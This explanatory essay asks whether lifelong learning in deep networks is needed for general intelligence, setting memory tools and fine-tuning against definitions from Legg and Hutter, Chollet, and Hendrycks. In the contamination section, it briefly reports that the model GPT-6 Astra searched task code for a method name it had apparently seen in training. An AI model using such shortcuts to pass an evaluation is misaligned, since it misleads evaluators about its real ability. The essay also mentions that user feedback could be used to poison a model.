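# Does Lifelong Learning in Deep Networks Count as General Intelligence?

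## What is lifelong learning in a deep network, and what is disputed about it?

Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, is a system's ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills from a stream of experience, and to use them, for as long as it operates. People do this without much thought. Researchers disagree about whether current AI systems do it at all, which depends partly on what counts as learning. They also disagree about whether AI systems need it to have general intelligence, roughly the ability to cope with a very wide range of tasks.

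A deep network is a large mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For each batch of examples, the training program measures how wrong the network's output is (the loss), calculates how the loss would change with a small increase in each weight (the gradient), and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: new weight = old weight − step size × gradient. A very long run of these steps can produce a language model, a network that predicts text and can therefore answer questions or write code. Fine-tuning continues this training from the weights an earlier round produced, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

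Deployment is the period after training, when people use the model. Its weights then normally stay fixed, while its input varies. The context window is the text a model can take in at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents a user has added. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, several companies had models with context windows of one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words) by January 2026. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

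### An assistant's first week

Suppose a firm uses an assistant that runs on a language model. On Monday the assistant approves a £900 refund, and an employee tells it that any refund above £500 needs a signature from the finance department. On Friday another customer asks for a £700 refund.

The correction stays in the context window for the rest of Monday's conversation, where the model can use it without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. If the firm saves nothing, the correction is lost when the conversation closes. On Friday the assistant starts with the same weights and an empty window, so it is as likely to make the mistake as it was before the correction. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the everyday example of a user who explains a topic in one conversation and finds no trace of the explanation in the next. *Memory-Centric Continual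 Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) reports that deployed agents, which are models that act through tools such as search or a database, repeat their errors in the same way.

Suppose the firm now saves notes, which can take several forms. *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. Some of its agents kept the whole conversation history, some rewrote a notepad at every turn, and some used Mem0, a tool that automatically extracts memories and fetches the ten most relevant at each new step. On Friday, the note about signatures has to get back into the context window and the model then has to act on it, and either step can fail. As a store of notes grows, stale and contradictory entries fill the search results, and a useful note can rank so low that no search returns it, although it is still on the disk. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for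 AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting".

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests the Monday-to-Friday case fairly directly. Models attempted 97 banking tasks four times each, and each task was a conversation with a simulated customer. The weights never changed. One version of the agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between runs. Another was told after each run only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large, an open-weights model, self-written lessons raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the agent without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 0.248 to 0.397. Each model also did better when given the other's notes, so a firm could in principle switch models and keep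 what the old one had learned.

The result, published in July 2026, calls for some caution. The tasks were repeated and the corrections contained their answers, so much of the gain may come from remembering particular solutions rather than from broader skill at banking. The feedback was also always correct, which can't be guaranteed in a real workplace. All three authors work for The Memory Company and were testing its own memory system. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that an agent with fixed weights cannot improve over time.

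The remaining possibility is that developers fine-tune the model on Monday's correction. Nobody then has to find a note on Friday, because the rule has become part of how the model turns input into output. The rule may also carry over to cases that no one wrote down, such as a £700 voucher in place of a refund. But an experience spread across the weights is hard to locate, so if the firm abolishes the signature rule, removing it from the model is much harder than deleting a line from a file. Training on the new rule may also damage older abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Tablan and colleagues add the cost of training equipment and of a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks after every update. Transformer adds that malicious users could easily corrupt the model if every piece of user feedback changed its weights. These problems partly explain why, as the 2026 essay *A Brief Introduction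 to Continual Learning* observes, no one yet ships continuous weight updates from user data at scale. Developers instead release retrained versions every few weeks and surround them with search and memory tools.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper from October, describes a system after *n* experiences as a pair (θₙ, sₙ), where θ is the weights and s is the context or memory around them. If the firm saves nothing, the pair is the same on Friday as it was on Monday morning. If it saves notes, s changes but θ stays the same (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ). Fine-tuning changes θ. Much of the dispute over whether current systems learn is about whether a change in s alone is enough.

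### From mobile robots to language-model agents

The idea of lifelong learning is much older than language models. Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, defined continual learning as "the constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind", with each skill built on earlier ones. Ring's program, CHILD, learned tasks through reward and then moved on to similar but harder tasks, which it learned faster. Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, described a robot that faces a collection of tasks over its lifetime and can therefore gather knowledge useful for more than one of them. Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, tried two methods for reusing knowledge across tasks on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, which had to navigate unknown indoor spaces and carry out a simple find-and-fetch task. They argued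 that without transfer between tasks, a robot would need too much real-world practice to learn anything complicated in a moderate time.

These authors were interested in how past learning speeds up later learning. Work on neural networks came to concentrate on the loss of what was learned earlier. Liu (2020), in *Learning on the Job*, says that "lifelong" and "continual" learning "basically mean the same thing", but that research called "lifelong" studied how old knowledge helps with new tasks, while research called "continual" mostly tried to prevent forgetting. Liu repeats a definition that includes the benefit to new tasks, in which a learner that has finished N tasks keeps a knowledge base, draws on it for task N+1, and updates it afterwards.

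Liu was dissatisfied with both traditions because people still chose the tasks, supplied the data and ended the learning before the system went into use. Liu's example of something better is a hotel robot that greets guests. It should detect that a guest is new, ask for a name, take some pictures, and recognise the guest next time, all while it keeps working. According to the August survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the classical work took for granted that learning happens before deployment, that the weights hold what the system has learned, and that gradient updates put it there. An agent that writes notes for itself while in use breaks all three assumptions.

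*Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) dates the turn to such agents to about 2023 and proposes a formal goal for them. The agent should maximise the sum J(T₁, π) + … + J(Tₙ, π) over all its tasks, where J(T, π) is the total reward that an agent with policy π (its rule for choosing actions) can expect on task T. This formula is less demanding than the text around it, because it doesn't include time or the order of the tasks. An agent that started with every skill and never learned anything more would achieve a perfect result.

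More recent definitions again include change over time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes. One of its tests used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. A good learner should replace the facts that had changed and leave the rest of its knowledge alone. In the firm, if the finance department raises the limit to £1,000 on Wednesday, an assistant that remembers Monday's correction perfectly but misses this change will get Friday's refund wrong. So a lifelong learner has to revise what it knows as well as keep it. The requirement to keep earlier abilities also separates lifelong learning from ordinary transfer learning, in which a network reuses old knowledge for a new task and is allowed to get worse at the old one.

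### Three claims inside one argument

Much of the current public argument goes back to a blog post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, in which he called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The popular argument is roughly that current models pass hard examinations but cannot learn on the job, so they are not generally intelligent. This argument contains two claims, that test scores measure skill and not the ability to learn, and that present systems do not learn over a lifetime of use. It also relies on a third, that lifelong learning is necessary for general intelligence, and some would add that it is sufficient.

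Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose an assistant sits an accountancy exam on its first morning and then improves every week with the help of its notes. The exam doesn't measure the improvement, so the claim about tests is true and the claim about present systems is false. Suppose instead that the assistant saves nothing and sits the exam twice, a week apart, with practice in between. This exam does measure learning, and the assistant shows none, so the claim about tests is false and the claim about present systems is true. In both cases, general intelligence could turn out to be broad competence, however a system acquired it, which would make the claim about general intelligence false. But if general intelligence does require lifelong learning, present assistants have it, and good tests already detect it, then only the claim about general intelligence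 is true.

The claim about tests is probably the easiest to accept, at least for the usual kind of benchmark. Hou and colleagues distinguish the capability a model ships with, which a static benchmark measures, from the capability it gains in operation, which shows only over a long run of work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes measuring the contribution of experience by running the system with its accumulated memory, running it again with the memory reset, and taking the difference in performance. A single exam score cannot supply that difference, so a high scorer may be a good or a poor learner.

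Whether present systems learn depends on what counts as part of the system. Transformer equates learning with a change in the weights, and on that view a chatbot with a memory feature resembles the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* instead treats memory as a place where learning can happen even if the model itself does not change. Hou and colleagues take a middle position. They say that if an employee writes the rule about signatures into the assistant's instructions, a person has done the learning, but a change driven by the assistant's own experience can count. Even if changes outside the weights count as learning, how much a system learns has to be measured. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model by 2026 standards, and found that methods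 which changed only the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones.

Some of the best-known replies to Patel address this claim but not the one about general intelligence. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Transformer quotes, expects larger systems to end up with something indistinguishable from human continual learning, without a special algorithm. His view is compatible with the belief that general intelligence requires this ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models without continual learning could still transform the world, but this concerns their effects, not their intelligence.

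Liu finds it hard to imagine a truly intelligent system that cannot learn continually, but that is an appeal to the human case more than an argument that continual learning is necessary for intelligence. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed offer an argument in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that constantly needs updating. Regular retraining by the developer would also update the approximation, so the argument needs the further premise that retraining comes too late or misses too much. The firm's refund rule makes that premise plausible, since it is unlikely to appear in anyone's next training run. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* challenges the claim of necessity, observing that a mathematician may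 learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, and yet the model may still reach new insights in that field.

Few people argue that lifelong learning is sufficient for general intelligence. Transformer mentions that social media algorithms already learn continuously, in a sense, since they adjust to each user's interests in real time. Years of such learning have made them good at choosing the next post, which is a narrow skill.

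## Which definitions of general intelligence require lifelong learning?

Three well-known definitions of general intelligence give different answers about whether it requires lifelong learning. One defines intelligence as the reward an agent can earn across all possible environments, another as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and a third as matching the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Only the third outright rules out a system that retains nothing from one week to the next, and critics can object that such a system fails only because it is not allowed to use notes.

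### Reward across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten informal definitions by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. Their summary was that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment μ is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program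 that describes it. Each extra bit halves the factor 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weighted sum of these expected rewards, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

This measure gives specialists very low scores. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which gets a very high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. They compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward. The crude learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment, so its Υ is higher.

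A high Υ requires learning. Suppose two environments look identical, and in each the agent presses left or right for 100 rounds and earns 0.01 for every correct press. Left is always correct in one, and right in the other. An agent that ignores its history averages 0.50 across the two, whatever rule it follows. An agent that starts with left and switches if it earns nothing gets 1.00 where left is correct and 0.99 where right is correct. Advance training can't raise the first agent's average, because only the reward from a press distinguishes the environments.

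But Legg and Hutter's definition does not require any change to a network's weights. It places no limits on how an agent works inside, and it formally treats every agent as a fixed rule for choosing actions based on its history. That includes AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Υ, which learns only in the sense that a longer history leads it to different actions. A language model with fixed weights that reads its history in the context window fits the same description, at least until the history outgrows the window.

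Lifelong learning is necessary for the maximum score but not for a very high one. Since the total reward in an environment can't exceed 1, the reward still to come must eventually shrink to almost nothing. An agent could therefore learn for an enormously long time, stop, and still score as close as one likes to an agent that never stopped. Stopping always lowers the score a little, though, because for any stopping time, some environments change their rules only afterwards. Every environment in the sum also starts with an empty history, so an agent gets no credit for bringing a skill from one environment to another, unless a whole series of tasks makes up a single environment.

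Two objections limit the formula's use. The first is that no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can approach the true value but never reach it, and they concede that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. The second objection is to the preference for simple environments, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects this justification. A different set of factors could change which agents score higher, but the two-button example would still hold as long as both environments counted equally.

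### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may adapt faster, but the adult can do far more. They answer that dealing with a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and that intelligence lies in how quickly one adapts. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) bases its definition on this distinction. It treats skill as only a product of intelligence, and argues that a developer can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills.

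The formal setting has a training phase and an evaluation phase. During training the system meets situations from a task, gets feedback on its responses, and keeps revising a "skill program" for that task. Evaluation freezes the latest program and tries it on new situations. With some of the symbols put into words, the formula is

intelligence over a scope = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

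The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. C is a curriculum, meaning one sequence of situations, responses and feedback, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula in which the system reaches θ, so a system that reaches it half the time loses about half its score.

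The other three quantities are measured relative to the shortest program that solves the task, whose length is its Kolmogorov complexity. *Priors* are the fraction of that program the system already supplies before training. *Experience* is the sum of the relevant information that is new to the system at each training step, divided by the program's length. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the program still missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if the simplest behaviour that works in training also works in evaluation.

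Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems learn to solve it, each starting with 100 relevant bits (priors of 0.1) and facing a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first absorbs what it needs in 10 steps, which provide 400 new bits in total, so its experience is 0.4. The second needs 100 steps. Information it fails to absorb counts as new each time it reappears, so its total reaches 1,400 bits and its experience is 1.4. If ω, θ and the probability of success are all 1, the first system scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1.0 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.4) ≈ 0.33, although both would get the same mark on a test at the end of training.

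On Chollet's measure, a system with the full solution to a task built in has a generalisation difficulty of zero, so it scores zero on that task however well it performs. He concludes that intelligence "must involve learning and adaptation". This rules out an assistant that knows everything in advance and never changes, which is how some people imagine a very large model with fixed weights.

Yet the formula does not require *lifelong* learning. For simplicity, Chollet resets the system's state at the start of every task, leaving only the built-in priors. A system that mastered each new task in minutes and then forgot it completely could get an excellent score. Chollet adds that the definitions could "readily" extend to lifelong learning, which would bring them closer to animals and people, but removing the reset would not be enough. Suppose the fast learner above had kept 200 useful bits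 from an earlier task. Its priors would rise to 0.3, and the experience it needed would fall to 0.2. The two would still add up to 0.5, so the quicker start would not raise its score. A measure for lifelong learners would presumably have to cover the system's whole history and count each lesson's benefit to all the later tasks it helped with.

Chollet presents the definition as a useful one for building tests, not as the one true account of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it. This matters for the claim of necessity because, if efficient learning is one sign of intelligence among several, a system that lacks it might still show the others.

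### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities based on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

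| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

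Long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the capability "to continually learn new information", is the ability closest to lifelong learning. The tester presents some material, then asks about it in a new session after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, so that the answer isn't in the context window. External tools such as internet search must be off. Four of the ten points are for associations, such as matching faces to names or carrying out a named procedure. Three are for remembering the gist, such as the plot of a 3,000-word story, and three are for exact recall of items such as a phone number or a list of 10 to 20 words. In one associative task, which closely resembles the case of the firm's refund rule, a user states a preference or corrects a fact, and a week later the system has to act on it without a reminder.

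GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts. This result was almost certain under these rules, because the models had fixed weights and an empty context window, and so had nowhere to store information.

Later scores are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. The following month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. It assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, including the unfamiliar interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depended heavily on whether the harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

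A system that stores nothing can score at most 90% on the Hendrycks scale, so it cannot be an AGI by this definition. Hendrycks et al. regard a total of 90% with 0% for storage as misleading. They describe such a system as having a kind of "amnesia" and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. The blog post *Continual Learning* mentions a critique by Fourati (2025), who would replace the plain average with a measure based on the generalised mean, a family of averages that can penalise low scores more heavily. With nine perfect scores and one zero, the plain average is 90%, but averaging the square roots and squaring the result gives 81%, and the geometric mean is zero.

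The requirement is also narrower than lifelong learning. *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them, because a continual learner must also generalise and adapt to a changing world. A system that recorded everything perfectly could pass the tests of exact recall without getting better at anything. The procedural tasks and corrected facts require more than recall, but none of the storage tests checks whether mastering one task makes the next one easier.

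### Notes, search and the rule against tools

One objection is that the zero results from the rule against memory tools rather than from a limit of the technology. Firms deploy models together with such tools, and a simple text file would be enough to bring back a phone number after 48 hours. If intelligence belongs to the whole system, it seems unfair to switch off the system's memory and then record that it has none. The rule may also be inconsistent. GPT-5 took the tests in its "Auto" mode, which allows it to reason in writing before it answers, and that also uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. It is not clear why written reasoning should count as part of the model's own ability when written notes do not.

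Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and distrust them for two main reasons. A long context window can stand in for storage, but it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. Search hides the model's inability to reliably retrieve what its weights already contain, and its lack of a lasting, updatable memory of its own experience. As one possible remedy, they suggest a module that continually adjusts the weights. Khoja, a co-author of the paper, and Hiscott defend the zero score in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). They call storage the most uncertain of the remaining gaps and think it needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Even so, Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028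 and 80% by the end of 2030.

The argument about scale is a good one, but testers could check it empirically by allowing notes and extending the delay. If notes fail over several weeks, the score will drop without any ban. If they work, this argument for a ban fails. The July 2026 banking experiment already suggests that notes can help, although its tasks were repeats. The argument about hidden weaknesses is stronger. To learn which part of a system is responsible for its performance, testers have to test the parts separately, just as a psychologist testing a person's memory takes away the notebook. But that justifies a ban only for diagnosis, and doesn't establish that a system which uses a notebook to remember lacks general intelligence. It would be sensible to report the storage score both with and without tools.

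Tests validated on humans can't settle whether general intelligence requires lifelong learning. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, it is an open question whether people and machines take these tests under comparable conditions of memory, tools and prompting, and the long record of human validation doesn't answer it. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities vary among people, nearly all of whom can form lasting memories, so it doesn't show that a mind without this ability could not be generally intelligent.

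A person with amnesia who can't form new memories has a severe disability, but may still reason, converse and solve unfamiliar problems for as long as they can hold them in mind. Most people would hesitate to say that such a person had lost general intelligence. Someone who believes general intelligence requires lifelong learning can reply that the person acquired those abilities through decades of learning, but a network also acquires its abilities through training and keeps them after training ends. The case for requiring lifelong learning is therefore strongest if general intelligence means being able to take on an open-ended job and get better at it over time, and weakest if it means the range of problems a system can handle today.

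### A controller that learns for ever in one factory

It is easier to judge whether lifelong learning is sufficient for general intelligence, and one example suggests it is not. Suppose a controller sets the kiln temperatures in a tile factory for forty years. When the supplier changes the clay or a burner wears out, more tiles crack, and the controller adjusts the heat until the losses fall. It remembers every clay it has worked with, so if an old supplier comes back, it sets the right temperature at once. The controller is a lifelong learner by any reasonable standard, since it keeps what it knows, uses it, and revises it when conditions change. Abel and colleagues say a problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if the best agents for it never stop learning, and the factory would fit that account too. But the controller can't do unrelated tasks, such as reading an invoice, and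 no one would call it generally intelligent.

The kiln controller would not count as generally intelligent under any of the three definitions. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, it resembles Deep Blue because it earns a high reward in one complicated environment and little elsewhere. Chollet defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, and the controller might score very well over a scope of kilns, but that scope is tiny. It could hardly begin the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, including most of the memory tests, which involve stories, faces and names.

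The controller most obviously lacks breadth. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how Morris and colleagues distinguish depth, meaning performance on particular tasks, from breadth, meaning generality across tasks. Forty years of practice have given the controller only depth. Researchers disagree about how much breadth is enough. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, whereas Chollet thinks that only a human range of tasks makes sense as a standard, because human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are very efficient at finding the shortest route through a modest number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms.

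Breadth is still not enough without transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Suppose the factory's owner buys a thousand separate controllers, one for each job in the firm, and a switch that sends each task to the right one. The collection is broad, and every controller in it learns for life. But when job 1,001 comes along, the new controller starts from nothing, even if the job is nearly the same as job 1,000. The early work on robots made transfer central, though a system can keep gaining knowledge and skills without much of it.

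How quickly a system learns also matters. A system that tried every possible solution would eventually learn almost any job, and Legg and Hutter observe that success in the very long run may therefore need little intelligence. A general learner must use what it already knows to become competent at an unfamiliar job after a reasonable amount of practice. Chollet's formula captures this requirement best. Lifelong learning lets a system accumulate knowledge, but it does not guarantee that the knowledge will help with any new job.

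Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph published independently in May, treats adaptive intelligence as a separate stage below general intelligence. A system at this stage has no "human-specified tunable hyperparameters" and performs competitively across a diverse range of tasks. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person chooses, rather than the system learning it from data, such as the size of each training step or the number of layers in a network. Kriuk describes four stages. Narrow systems have many hyperparameters. Automated systems tune them with another program, which has settings of its own. Adaptive systems have none left for people to choose, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk acknowledges that no system without hyperparameters exists yet.

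Kriuk judges any candidate bridge between narrow and general intelligence by three properties. Large models do extremely well on coverage, the variety of tasks they can handle. They do moderately well on adapting without human help, because someone still has to write the prompt or choose what to retrieve, choices that Kriuk also counts as hyperparameters. Kriuk gives them almost no credit for structural adaptation, because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, remains a transformer even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem better. It is debatable whether this last failing matters, since a model that can write and run a program for a decision tree gets the benefit of one without changing its own structure.

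Under this proposal, the kiln controller would fall short even if it tuned all its own settings, because it doesn't handle diverse tasks. But the number of settings is an odd measure of adaptation, because a developer can reduce it to zero by fixing every value in the code, which makes the system more rigid. The definition also doesn't require memory. A system that configured itself perfectly for each new task and then erased everything would count as adaptive, so a system can reach Kriuk's middle stage without lifelong learning. The final stage requires a system to set its own goals, which the other definitions don't. Legg and Hutter supply the agent's goal through the reward, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that autonomous agency lies outside the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. Under that definition, a system that worked only on goals set by other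 people could still be an AGI if it had long-term memory.

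## Why might high test scores not show an ability to learn?

A model can do well on a test because it learns quickly, or because its developer has already trained it on thousands of similar tasks. Developers now pay for a great deal of such training, and several researchers conclude that rising scores are poor evidence of an ability to learn new work. Their argument is good, but it doesn't prove that models learn badly. In 2026 models settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so they can't just be repeating answers from their training data.

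### The argument from targeted training

1. Developers buy data from experts and build practice environments in order to teach models particular skills.
2. The models' scores on tests of those skills go up.
3. This preparation would raise the scores even if the models were no better than before at picking up unfamiliar work.
4. So the higher scores do not show that the models have become better at picking up unfamiliar work.

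There is good evidence that developers prepare models in this way. A practice environment is often a copy of software, such as a food-delivery website, where a model attempts the same kinds of task over and over. A program checks whether each attempt worked, and training changes the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that more than 35 companies sell such environments. A copied website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) put the revenue of ScaleAI and SurgeAI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from the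 big AI labs.

It is harder to establish how much of the rise in scores comes from this preparation. Millidge compares two open-weights models, Llama 2 and Qwen3, which have nearly identical designs and training methods, and notes that Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also saw huge amounts of computer-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. But Qwen3's training set was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better-targeted data. Millidge presents the claim as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers some support, since it counts better data as part of what people call "algorithmic progress", a name it describes as a bit misleading.

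Millidge also proposes an experiment to test the claim. Researchers would train a 2022 model design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same amount of computation each time. Suppose the old design scored 40 with the old data and 70 with the new, while the new design scored 45 and 76. Most of the improvement would then come from the data. But this result would not settle the third premise, because the new data might also have made the models better learners. To find out, the researchers would need to give all four models an unfamiliar job and compare how much instruction each needed.

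### Contamination, targeted training and slow learning

Critics of test scores make at least three different complaints, and each calls for different evidence.

Contamination means the test's own questions or answers were in the training data. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a likely case from October. In their study for the research group Epoch AI, models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper, which used a method called SDPO. Some newer models had probably seen that paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for "SDPO", although nothing in the task was supposed to tell it about the method. The usual check is to write new questions of the same type and difficulty. If a model does much worse on these, it probably memorised the old ones.

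Targeted training can raise a model's score even on new questions, so using new questions isn't enough to detect it. Millidge imagines two children with equal aptitude, one raised from birth to pass a certain exam and the other brought up in the jungle. The first child would do far better, even on questions neither has seen. To detect this preparation, testers need tasks that people find as hard as the original ones but that the model hasn't practised. For instance, Millidge expects Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. A developer could test more directly by training two copies of a model, one with the practice environments and one without, and comparing them on familiar and unfamiliar software.

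A system has poor sample efficiency if it needs many more examples or attempts than a person to reach the same level of skill. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, studied human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of tens of thousands of years before it reached the top league. No human professional has had more than a few decades of practice. AlphaStar's opponents could confirm its skill, but its rank didn't show how much practice it had needed. To measure sample efficiency, testers have to give people and models the same new task and count the attempts each needs to reach a set standard, which is close to what Chollet's measure is meant to capture.

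Such a comparison is hard to make fairly because both sides bring earlier experience to the task. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton complains that developers have fed language models so much that outsiders can only guess what they already knew. It is also hard to tell how much a person already knows. In his December 2025 letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng observes that people have read far less text than a leading model and practised far less with computers, yet can generalise to a much wider range of tasks. He suggests that one reason may be continuous learning from feedback. Another may be that people represent images and other non-text input better, and there may be other mechanisms that no one understands yet. So even if the gap is as wide as Ng believes, a lack of lifelong learning may explain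 only part of it.

### Could developers prepare a model for everything?

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* goes further and uses developers' spending as evidence about the models. Patel argues that training models in advance to use Excel is pointless if they will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't. Since the labs keep paying for this training, Patel infers that they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

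This inference is weaker than it looks, because one round of training can serve every user. If a $20,000 environment teaches a model to use a website, and a million people then use the model, the cost is two cents each. That could be worth paying even if each copy of the model could learn the website in an afternoon. Patel agrees that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools such as web browsers, but he replies that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, and that AI systems have no robust and efficient way to pick these up.

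Patel's best example comes from a dinner conversation in which a biologist said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and would be easy to train a model for. Patel doesn't dispute that, but he argues that the training would have to suit the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist's next small task would need separate training. A new human colleague would only need someone to explain the difference and correct a few mistakes. This example is more convincing than the one about Excel because few other employers would share the cost of the training.

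Patel also points to robots. People need very little training to control today's robots remotely and do useful work, so the hardware must be good enough. Yet companies have to collect data from a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry. This suggests that the robots' software learns slowly, although the human operators start with decades of experience handling objects.

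Sutton's view that the world is far more complex than any agent also implies that no agent can be fully prepared in advance. He told Patel that people become useful at work by getting to know their own particular part of the world, including the preferences of the people they work with. For Sutton, learning from experience means doing something, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model instead learns from examples of what people did in various situations, and it gets no such examples once it is in use. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematical problem will often notice that its approach is wrong and change it. Sutton was not persuaded, because he thinks a system only makes real predictions about the world if it changes when events turn out differently. But the banking agents from July 2026 used notes to change their behaviour after failing, so his description doesn't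 fit every system with fixed weights.

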